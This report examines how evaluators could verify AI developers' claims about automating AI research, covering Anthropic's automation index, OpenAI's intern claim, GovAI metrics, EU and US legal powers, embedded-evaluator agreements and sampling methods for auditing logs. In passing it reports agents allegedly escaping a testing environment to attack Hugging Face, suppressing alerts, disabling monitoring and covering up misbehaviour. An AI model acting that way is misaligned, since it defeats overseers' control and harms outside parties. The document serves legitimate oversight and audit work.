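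Shares also depend on the total that the developer divides by. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million changes a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5% of all public changes. It also reports that GitHub processes 275 million changes a week. The 2.6 million are less than 1% of that total, though they leave out any changes Claude Code makes in private repositories.

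Comparisons between companies are even weaker. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that Alphabet told investors AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure is 80%, but without matching definitions the gap could reflect how each company credits an edited draft. Even a fully specified share is weak evidence of research speed. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, so a higher share may only leave more code waiting for review. Inferring uplift from the share takes further assumptions.

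### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

This definition is more precise than most, and an evaluator could test it once OpenAI specifies three more things. The first is the set of tasks. "Well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult, and someone has to define the tasks. If a senior researcher spends a day writing instructions for a three-day task, the system saves at most two days. The evaluator would want to see how OpenAI chose the tasks, preferably from a list it fixed before the system attempted them.

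OpenAI also needs to state a success rate and who judges success. METR's measure of autonomy uses a 50% success rate, but a research manager would probably not keep an intern who failed half of their assignments.

The amount of human help matters just as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of 4–8 hours still needed human intervention. That figure covers only successes, so if agents succeeded on, for example, 60 of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 30 without help. It is also unclear whether 4–8 hours matches "a few days" in the definition. It could if the hours are the agent's running time, since an agent may do in that time what takes a person a few days. If they are the hours a person would need, the evidence concerns much shorter tasks than the claim does.

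A testable version would be, for example, that the system completed at least 70% of 200 listed tasks, that each task would take an experienced OpenAI researcher two to four days, and that staff spent no more than an hour on each, including writing the instructions and reviewing the result.

### Fourteen metrics from GovAI

Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern are figures the companies chose themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI, instead starts from what governments and companies need to know about AI R&D automation and derives 14 metrics from that. The metrics cover how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the research. Developers' headline figures rarely cover oversight. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets.

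Five of the metrics come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily operations and four from how the company organises its staff, money and permissions. Chan and colleagues discuss how each metric could mislead, and financial auditing procedures suggest ways to check most of them.

| Metric | Who holds the data | How an evaluator could check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
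| Scores on tests of AI R&D skills | Anyone for released models, the developer for others | Rerun the tests | Most tests cover software engineering, and answers leak into training data |
| Trials of people with AI, people alone and AI alone | Whoever runs the trial | Design the trial and keep the raw results | Results vary with the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | The developer | Recalculate from training records and repeat some runs | Better data or larger runs can cause the gain without any automation |
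| Staff views of their productivity | The developer | Run the survey independently | Staff stop counting tasks that they no longer see as their job |
| How researchers spend their time | The developer, if it tracks time | Compare with calendars and code records | Software can't see mental effort or thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI-generated work | The developer's review records | Review a random sample again | Checks may catch human errors better than AI errors |
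| Number of researchers | Personnel department, partly public profiles | Compare with payroll and tax records | Headcount can rise while people remain the bottleneck |
| Compute by activity | The developer, with totals at cloud providers | Match job logs to providers' bills | Companies sort activities differently |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Finance department | Trace to the audited accounts | Chip prices and large training runs also move it |
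| What AI systems may do without approval | Security and engineering teams | Compare the list with access logs | Exceptions or rubber-stamp approvals may be common |

The other four metrics concern oversight more directly. They cover whether monitoring would catch a model told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misconduct, how often they have tried to subvert real work, and how much they contribute to decisions such as launching a training run.

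No single metric is enough. Compute's share of spending, for example, can rise for reasons other than automation. If a developer spends $6 billion a year on compute for R&D and $2 billion on staff and everything else, the share is 75%. If chip prices then rise by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 82%, which looks like rapid automation. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the share alongside the breakdown of compute by activity. If agents are replacing human work, compute for running models inside the company should grow relative to both compute for training and compute for serving customers, which grows with sales anyway.

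The paper also rates how sensitive each metric is. Staff surveys are cheap and reveal little to competitors, but they rest on opinion. The breakdown of compute rests on records that developers already track closely for cost, but it is highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and priorities. The paper therefore suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for compute, spending shares, subversion incidents and the use of AI in major decisions, and possibly publish only industry totals. It suggests that outside groups estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and build survey questions and time-tracking tools for companies to use.

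Chan and colleagues concede that most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. They also warn that the metrics could miss the most important change, because AI might do nearly every task while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the pace of progress. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. An evaluator who verified every metric in the table would still need to know which task is the bottleneck.

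### Whether developers should share one definition

Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures regularly, but acknowledges that no standard method exists, according to Business Today. The case for a standard is strongest where a law or safety commitment depends on a number. Developers' own thresholds don't even measure the same thing. As Chan and colleagues report, Anthropic's doubling threshold measures acceleration against the pace of 2018–2024. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is closer to a measure of uplift, since it compares a model's impact to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. A regulator could not tell from the two companies' reports which of them had automated more. Industry totals are meaningless for the same reason, because they add up figures that measure different things.

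A common definition would have drawbacks beyond the staff time needed to apply it. Developers organise research differently, so a shared list of tasks would fit some of them badly. The work also changes quickly: reviewing an agent's output hardly existed as a research task a few years ago. A standard fixed in 2026 around Epoch AI's first attempt could be out of date before a regulator had finished consulting on it. Once every developer reports the same measure, each also has a reason to reorganise its records so that its figure looks good.

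A common definition is much harder to adopt for some figures than for others. For headcount, compute and spending, it is probably worth imposing one now. Companies already keep these records, and Chan and colleagues point out that standard tax definitions of R&D could make spending comparable between companies. For judgements like AL3 versus AL4, it makes more sense for each developer to keep its own method for now, provided that it publishes the method and recalculates old figures whenever the method changes.

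Evaluators could still make the ratings roughly comparable with little effort. They could assemble a few hundred descriptions of research tasks, with the confidential details removed, and ask every developer to rate the same set using its own procedure. If one company's procedure puts 40% of the set at AL4 and another's puts 20% there, readers could adjust for that difference when comparing the companies' headline figures. Evaluators could also use the set to detect when a company's procedure becomes more generous from one year to the next, if they keep part of the set secret so that nobody can tune a procedure to it. Developers would have to agree to contribute tasks, and removing the confidential details may also remove some of what a rater needs.

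## Getting access to the evidence: legal powers and voluntary agreements

To test the 26% claim, an evaluator needs the full list of August's tasks, the instructions that Anthropic gave its rating model, the messages and logs that the model read, and the names of the staff who did the work. Anthropic holds all of this, so an outsider can see it only if the company agrees to share it or a law requires it to.

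Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws to address catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps to build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. These laws usually cover research automation figures indirectly, when a developer's own safety policy depends on them, as Anthropic's does through its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. For each power, an evaluator needs to know who may inspect the evidence, whether the power covers internal deployment, whether it covers automation figures, and what happens if the developer refuses.

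### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act makes it keep, plus any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) and to source code. Under Article 93 it can then require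 the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses, or that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no right to enter offices or question staff, although its competition investigators can do both.

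It is unclear how far these powers cover internal deployment. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an unreleased research model qualifies for this exemption. The Commission could answer that a model that writes code and training data for the next commercial model is essential to that product. This matters because METR attributed its higher figure for Anthropic's acceleration to unreleased models.

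The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they assess risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also test the riskiest models, with exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Even with generous access, evaluators would be testing what a model can do, and the Commission would still need an Article 91 request to find out how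 much of a company's research the model actually does.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones). Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers internal deployment, but the state receives the developer's own summary, and no outsider gets access to the underlying records. If Anthropic relied on its automation index in such an assessment, officials might see the 26% figure but not the task ratings. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty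 of up to $1 million per violation.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, would do little to open records. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. A developer that did not want to show its records could choose not to apply. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules, but would not require developers to admit them. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill gave SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of state frontier-safety statutes, but not SB 813 or AB 1405.

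Illinois goes further than California, because SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits help verify automation figures depends on what the auditor has to test. An auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its safety framework would have to look at the evidence on the doubling threshold, but would have little reason to examine the records behind the claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, because no safety commitment depends on that number.

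New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not require an outside audit. A New York State Senate bill would have a state office accredit outside verifiers and specify the access that large developers must give them. The office could list particular records, such as the breakdown of compute by activity, and update the list as research changes.

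### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that Trahan's office summarised is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December.

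The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce, who would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, these assessments would take place at least once every six months. Trahan's office says the verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time".

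The rules would clearly cover internal deployment. A developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its use inside the company.

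Access to automation figures is less certain. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or evades control. Fast research alone doesn't qualify. A verifier could still examine an automation figure if the developer's framework relied on it. She might also propose measuring the share of research done by AI when she applied for a licence, because applicants would have to submit the metrics and methods they plan to use. The Department of Commerce would then have to decide whether that measure belonged in the assessment.

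Auditors' access to staff may have narrowed as the bill developed. The discussion draft of June 2026 gave auditors full access to company records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The summary of the July bill from Trahan's office lists only documents. Losing access to staff would make automation figures harder to verify, because written records probably overstate what AI contributed and the researchers involved are the best check on them.

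The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties on developers for catastrophic risk, so it could cancel the Illinois audits before they start. Developers would have a year after enactment to hire their first federal auditor. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the federal audits might not begin sooner than those in Illinois.

### Subpoenas

Government bodies can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, without needing an AI law. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which polices deceptive business practices), the SEC and committees of Congress all have this kind of power, and it covers internal deployment.

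In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). About 700 OpenAI agents had allegedly escaped a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta sued on 16 November. His complaint says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. If he is right, an investigator can subpoena a company and still not know how much he has missed. OpenAI replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address such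 incidents, and no court has ruled.

Investigators can demand only material relevant to something they have authority to investigate. The FTC, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, could demand the records behind an automation figure if it suspected that the figure misled customers. The SEC could do so if a company quoted the figure to buyers of its shares. A committee of Congress needs a legislative purpose, and pending AI bills would easily provide one.

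If a company refuses a subpoena, the agency asks a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeys the court risks fines for contempt. Congress can hold a company's officers in contempt and refer them to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Either route can take months, and by then the disputed figure may be out of date. Subpoenas also work best on documents that already exist, so an evaluator who wants staff to re-rate 300 tasks from August needs the developer's cooperation.

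| Power | Status | Who may look | Internal deployment | Research automation figures | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Disputed for models never released | If needed to judge compliance | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside examiner; the state gets summaries | Yes, in summaries | If the developer's risk assessment uses them | Up to $1 million per violation |
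| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills introduced in 2025 | Certifiers or auditors the developer invites | By agreement | By agreement | No penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Depends on the audit's scope | Depends on the audit's scope | Breach of state law |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No outside examiner; the state gets reports | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
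| FRONTIER Act | In House committees in September 2026 | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yes | If the framework or the verifier's plan includes them | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Subpoena | Available now | Attorneys general, FTC, SEC, Congress | Yes | If relevant to the inquiry | Court order, then contempt |

### The pledges of September 2026

No government has yet used any of these powers to check a research automation figure in public. The only detailed outside look so far, METR's at Anthropic, happened because the company agreed to it.

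Until the autumn of 2026, agreements between developers and evaluators were mostly narrow. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI provided API access to the model, a version without its usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning text and written answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. One wider exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR saw evidence on research automation piecemeal. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had received some of the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report through other projects.

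On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI developers with nearly the same access as employees, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would match the commitment.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

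### What Anthropic and OpenAI have provided

Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-October that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models act as their developers intend. The exceptions are customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture.

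These exceptions would do little to hinder a check of the automation index, because task records, logs, surveys and compute budgets all remain open in principle. Lacking access to the architecture would be a bigger problem for an evaluator studying acceleration. A better design can raise benchmark scores without any contribution from AI researchers, and she would have trouble separating the two causes.

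METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and may publish without Anthropic's approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Anthropic has also appointed the consultancy Accenture, which has other business with the company, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

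Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison counts against the company, since large banks get teams of resident examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave other things unread. His objection is weaker for checking a single figure, because two people could probably re-rate a few hundred tasks in several weeks, although the same six researchers also have to cover incidents and safety practices.

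METR probably did much of its acceleration study before the October announcement, so the study provides little evidence of what employee-level access adds. A better test will be whether METR's next estimate relies less on figures that Anthropic selected and more on records that METR's researchers found.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Their subjects are:

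- whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice (Apollo, six people for four months);
- misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results (METR);
- the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, six weeks at first);
- what happens inside models during training (Goodfire, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers).

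None of these projects covers OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern, or any other measure of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's project is also narrower than the survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small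 improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which illustrates how little the accord demands. For research automation, the lack of Slack access would matter most, because Anthropic built its automation index partly from Slack messages. An evaluator at OpenAI who could read code but not conversations would miss much of what people decided.

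### How much access each level of assurance needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to compare these arrangements. At higher levels, an auditor should get more access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. The paper concerns safety and security claims in general, but the same reasoning applies to a figure such as the 26%.

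At AAL-1, Anthropic would give the evaluator its method and results. The evaluator could recalculate the percentage and question the definitions, but would have to trust that the task list was complete and the ratings were honest. This check is quick, and a developer risks little by agreeing to it.

At AAL-2, she could draw her own sample from the task records, choose which staff to interview, and compare the ratings with compute use. If 26% of the work were rated AI-led but agents used almost none of the compute for experiments, she would want to know why. She would still rely on records that the company's own systems produced.

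AAL-3 would rely on fewer of these assumptions. The evaluator would probably need standing access to the systems that create the logs, to watch records accumulate over months instead of receiving them afterwards. At AAL-4 she would have to rule out material deception, including fabricated logs and research in an undisclosed data centre. That might require tamper-resistant records from the chips, which no evaluator can obtain today. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to help test methods for both levels before anyone needs them.

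METR's position at Anthropic since October looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because the team has internal tools and can talk to staff across subjects. OpenAI's pilots examine a few subjects in depth, so they lack the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

A regulator deciding whether a developer has crossed a threshold that brings expensive duties should probably require at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the developer chooses most of the evidence.

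### Showing sensitive records without handing them over

Some of the evidence is so sensitive that a developer will not let it leave its offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Courts already use a similar arrangement in software patent cases, where they often let outside experts read the source code only on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room, and limit what they can print. This method would suit a memo explaining what drives a developer's speed-up, but it would be far too slow for tens of thousands of task records.

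The developer can instead run queries on the records while the evaluator watches. In a check of the automation index, this could work as follows:

1. The evaluator writes the query in advance, for instance a count of August's tasks by automation level, team and estimated human hours.
2. Before the first session, the developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single record, and gives it to her.
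3. At each session, an engineer recomputes the hash in front of her and runs the query.
4. She leaves with the totals, and the task records stay where they were.

The hash shows that nobody changed the dataset after the developer handed over the code, but the developer might have left out inconvenient tasks before then. To check, the evaluator can collect tasks from elsewhere, such as interviews or published release notes, and ask the engineer to look them up. Suppose the developer has left out 10% of its tasks and the evaluator's list has 20. If missing tasks are as likely as any others to be on the list, the chance that all 20 are in the dataset is 0.9^20, about 12%. With 40 tasks it falls to about 1.5%. The evaluator should not tell the developer in advance which tasks she will choose.

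Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, a model inside the developer's network could read every Slack message about August's tasks, re-rate all of the tasks rather than a sample, and send the evaluator only the ratings.

The difficulty is that the developer's own model might be the one reading the messages. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical infrastructure. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report of agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An evaluator could bring a model from a different company, or one whose weights are public, and install it inside the developer's network. She should still read some of the messages herself,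 because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### The developers' case against wide access

Developers fear leaks most. Anthropic cites commercial secrets to defend its redactions, and also says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Evaluators have had security problems too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted outside their intended testing boundaries at two outside testing partners. An evaluator that works with several rival developers is also an attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

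Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Records kept inside a company aren't necessarily safe either, since the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing environment. Checking an automation figure is also less dangerous than many other audits because it requires neither model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) nor instructions for misuse. The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to checking acceleration figures, because an evaluator has to ask what causes the speed-up, and Anthropic redacts that information. Having a small team read the records on site suits that part of the work best.

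The financial cost of an audit is a weaker objection. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so an audit costing $25 million, as Enron's did in 2000, would take less than 1% of that. Staff time is harder to spare, because the people who can explain how a training run went are also needed for the next one. An evaluator can reduce the burden by starting with records and interviewing staff only about what the records leave unclear.

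A developer that opens its records also risks giving evidence to future opponents in court. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites incidents that the company itself had reported to the attorney general. A company that kept poor records or refused access might face lighter consequences, which gives developers an incentive to do the same. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by making refusal expensive, as the FRONTIER Act would with its daily penalties. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that refuses mainly risks its reputation.

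## Testing logs, code records and ratings made by AI

An evaluator with access to August's records can test Anthropic's 26% figure by first checking that the set of records is complete. She then traces some tasks from the published figure back to the original records, and others from the records forward to the figure. Finally, she recalculates the percentage. She does this last because a correct recalculation means little if a fifth of the tasks never entered the dataset.

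### The records that exist

AI agents leave much more evidence of their work than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that agents' logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work, and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with staff.

Anthropic has disclosed how large these records are. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system later analyses transcripts, which record step by step what an agent read, wrote and did. Each week it flags about 100,000 of them for further automated review, and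 about 50 reach a human.

| Record | What an evaluator can learn from it | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | What a person asked for, what the agent did, how often someone stepped in | What people thought or said away from the screen |
| Code changes and reviews | Who submitted and approved each change, and what reviewers wrote | Whose idea it was, and often whether AI wrote the code |
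| Compute scheduling logs | Which jobs ran, when, on how many chips and from whose account | Whether a person or an agent chose the experiment |
| Slack messages and documents | Who proposed something and who decided | Spoken decisions, and which messages an agent drafted |
| Monitoring logs | Which actions the monitor blocked or flagged | Misconduct that the monitor missed |

Even a simple count of hours from these records depends on how working time is defined. By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six times as many hours as its staff, but they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If the sixfold figure includes waiting time, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per hour of human work.

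An evaluator can also check the published numbers against one another before asking for any data. Running 30,000 agents for all of August gives about 22 million agent-hours, so a billion decisions is about 45 per agent per hour, which is plausible. The transcript numbers are harder to reconcile. Business Today reports that the second system flagged one to two transcripts per 1,000. If that came to 100,000 a week, the system was reading 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The agents made about 230 million decisions a week, or only two to five per transcript, which is very few for an agent doing research. The second system might cover other platforms too, or Anthropic might split long sessions into many short transcripts. Neither would be a mistake, but the evaluator should ask how "decision" and "transcript" are defined before relying on either count.

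### Is the set of records complete?

The best way to test whether a list of experiments is complete is to compare it with a list from a separate system. Suppose Anthropic's task list for August contains 800 experiments and the compute scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, recorded 900. If 720 experiments appear in both, the task list includes 80% of the scheduler's experiments. If it also includes 80% of the experiments the scheduler did not record, there were 1,000 in total and the task list omits 200. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of the next catch is marked. The estimate is probably too low for experiments, because a quick test on a spare machine is likely to be missing from both lists.

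Code histories are harder to tamper with than most records. In Git, the standard system for storing code, each change carries a fingerprint that depends on all the changes before it, so deleting an old change alters every later fingerprint. An administrator can still rewrite the whole history, but the new version will no longer match the copies on engineers' laptops.

An evaluator who works inside the company can also plant test records. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, so they could give agents a few dozen harmless tasks and then look for each one in the transcripts, the scheduler's logs and the dataset behind the index. If five of 40 were missing from the dataset, some of the real work is probably missing too.

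### Tracing and recalculating

The evaluator traces backwards by drawing a sample of the tasks that Anthropic counted as AL4, the "leads" level. She checks the transcripts, code changes and messages for each task to see whether it existed, the team finished it in August, Claude did most of it and a person supervised. This catches wrongly counted tasks that inflate the figure.

To trace forwards, she starts from the original records, for instance by picking agent sessions at random. She then checks that the work in each session appears in the task list and has a sensible rating. She may find experiments that an agent ran overnight and nobody entered as a task.

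Recalculating reported figures can reveal errors. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Readers of the summary could not have noticed the mistake, and a single answer can shift the result of a small survey.

The evaluator should also run the rating model a second time on the same tasks, since language models can give different answers to the same question. If the share at AL4 is 26% on one run and 23% on the next, the published figure needs a margin of error for that reason alone.

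### Why 59 records, and what they leave open

An evaluator can't read a billion decisions, so she has to work from samples. Suppose she draws 59 tasks at random and finds that the records support every one. If 5% of all the tasks were unsupported, the chance of drawing 59 supported ones in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the tasks are unsupported.

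To support a tighter limit e on the error rate, a verifier needs a sample of about 3/e records with no errors, which is 299 records for a limit of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The size of the set being sampled hardly matters, so 59 records with no errors are enough to support a 5% limit for 2,000 tasks or for a billion decisions. To allow for one error and still support the 5% limit, she should plan from the start to draw 93 records.

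The headline can be off by more than 5% even if the error rate is below 5%. If 5% of all tasks were wrongly rated AL4, the true share would be 21%, not 26%. The arithmetic also covers only errors that she can recognise in tasks that are in the dataset, so she would not catch a convincing forged transcript or a list that leaves out a whole team.

An evaluator can learn little about rare events from a small random sample. A random sample of 59 decisions has about a 1 in 800 chance of including even one that the monitor blocked. To judge whether the monitor blocks the right things, the evaluator should draw one sample from the roughly 21,000 blocked decisions and a much larger one from those it allowed.

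Anthropic's claim that 100% of agents' actions pass through the monitor is even harder to verify, because no sample can prove that every action was monitored. If an auditor matched 3,000 random actions to entries in the monitor's log without finding a gap, she could say that the monitor covers at least 99.9% of actions. Up to a million actions in every billion could still be unmonitored. It would be better to test whether an agent can act at all while the monitor is switched off.

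### Checking ratings made by a model

The index depends most on the ratings that Anthropic's model gave. To check them, the evaluator draws 300 tasks at random and gives the records to two experienced researchers. They rate each task separately, without seeing the model's rating or each other's, and discuss their differences only afterwards. Suppose the results are these:

| | Researchers: AL4 | Researchers: below AL4 | Total |
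|---|---|---|---|
| Model: AL4 | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Model: below AL4 | 10 | 212 | 222 |
| Total | 64 | 236 | 300 |

The model puts 78 of the 300 tasks at AL4, which is 26%. It catches about 85% of the tasks that the researchers place there (54 of 64) and wrongly flags about 10% of the others (24 of 236). The earlier formula for the reported share can be solved for the true share p:

p = (reported share − f) / (1 − m − f)

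If 15% of AL4 work is missed (m = 0.15) and 10% of other work is wrongly promoted to AL4 (f = 0.10), the true share is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.75, or about 21%.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the estimate of f, based on 236 tasks, has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true share would be 25% if f were 6%, and 17% if f were 14%. For August alone, the evaluator could report the researchers' own count, 64 out of 300. The formula is more useful for teams or weeks that only the model rated, as long as the model makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

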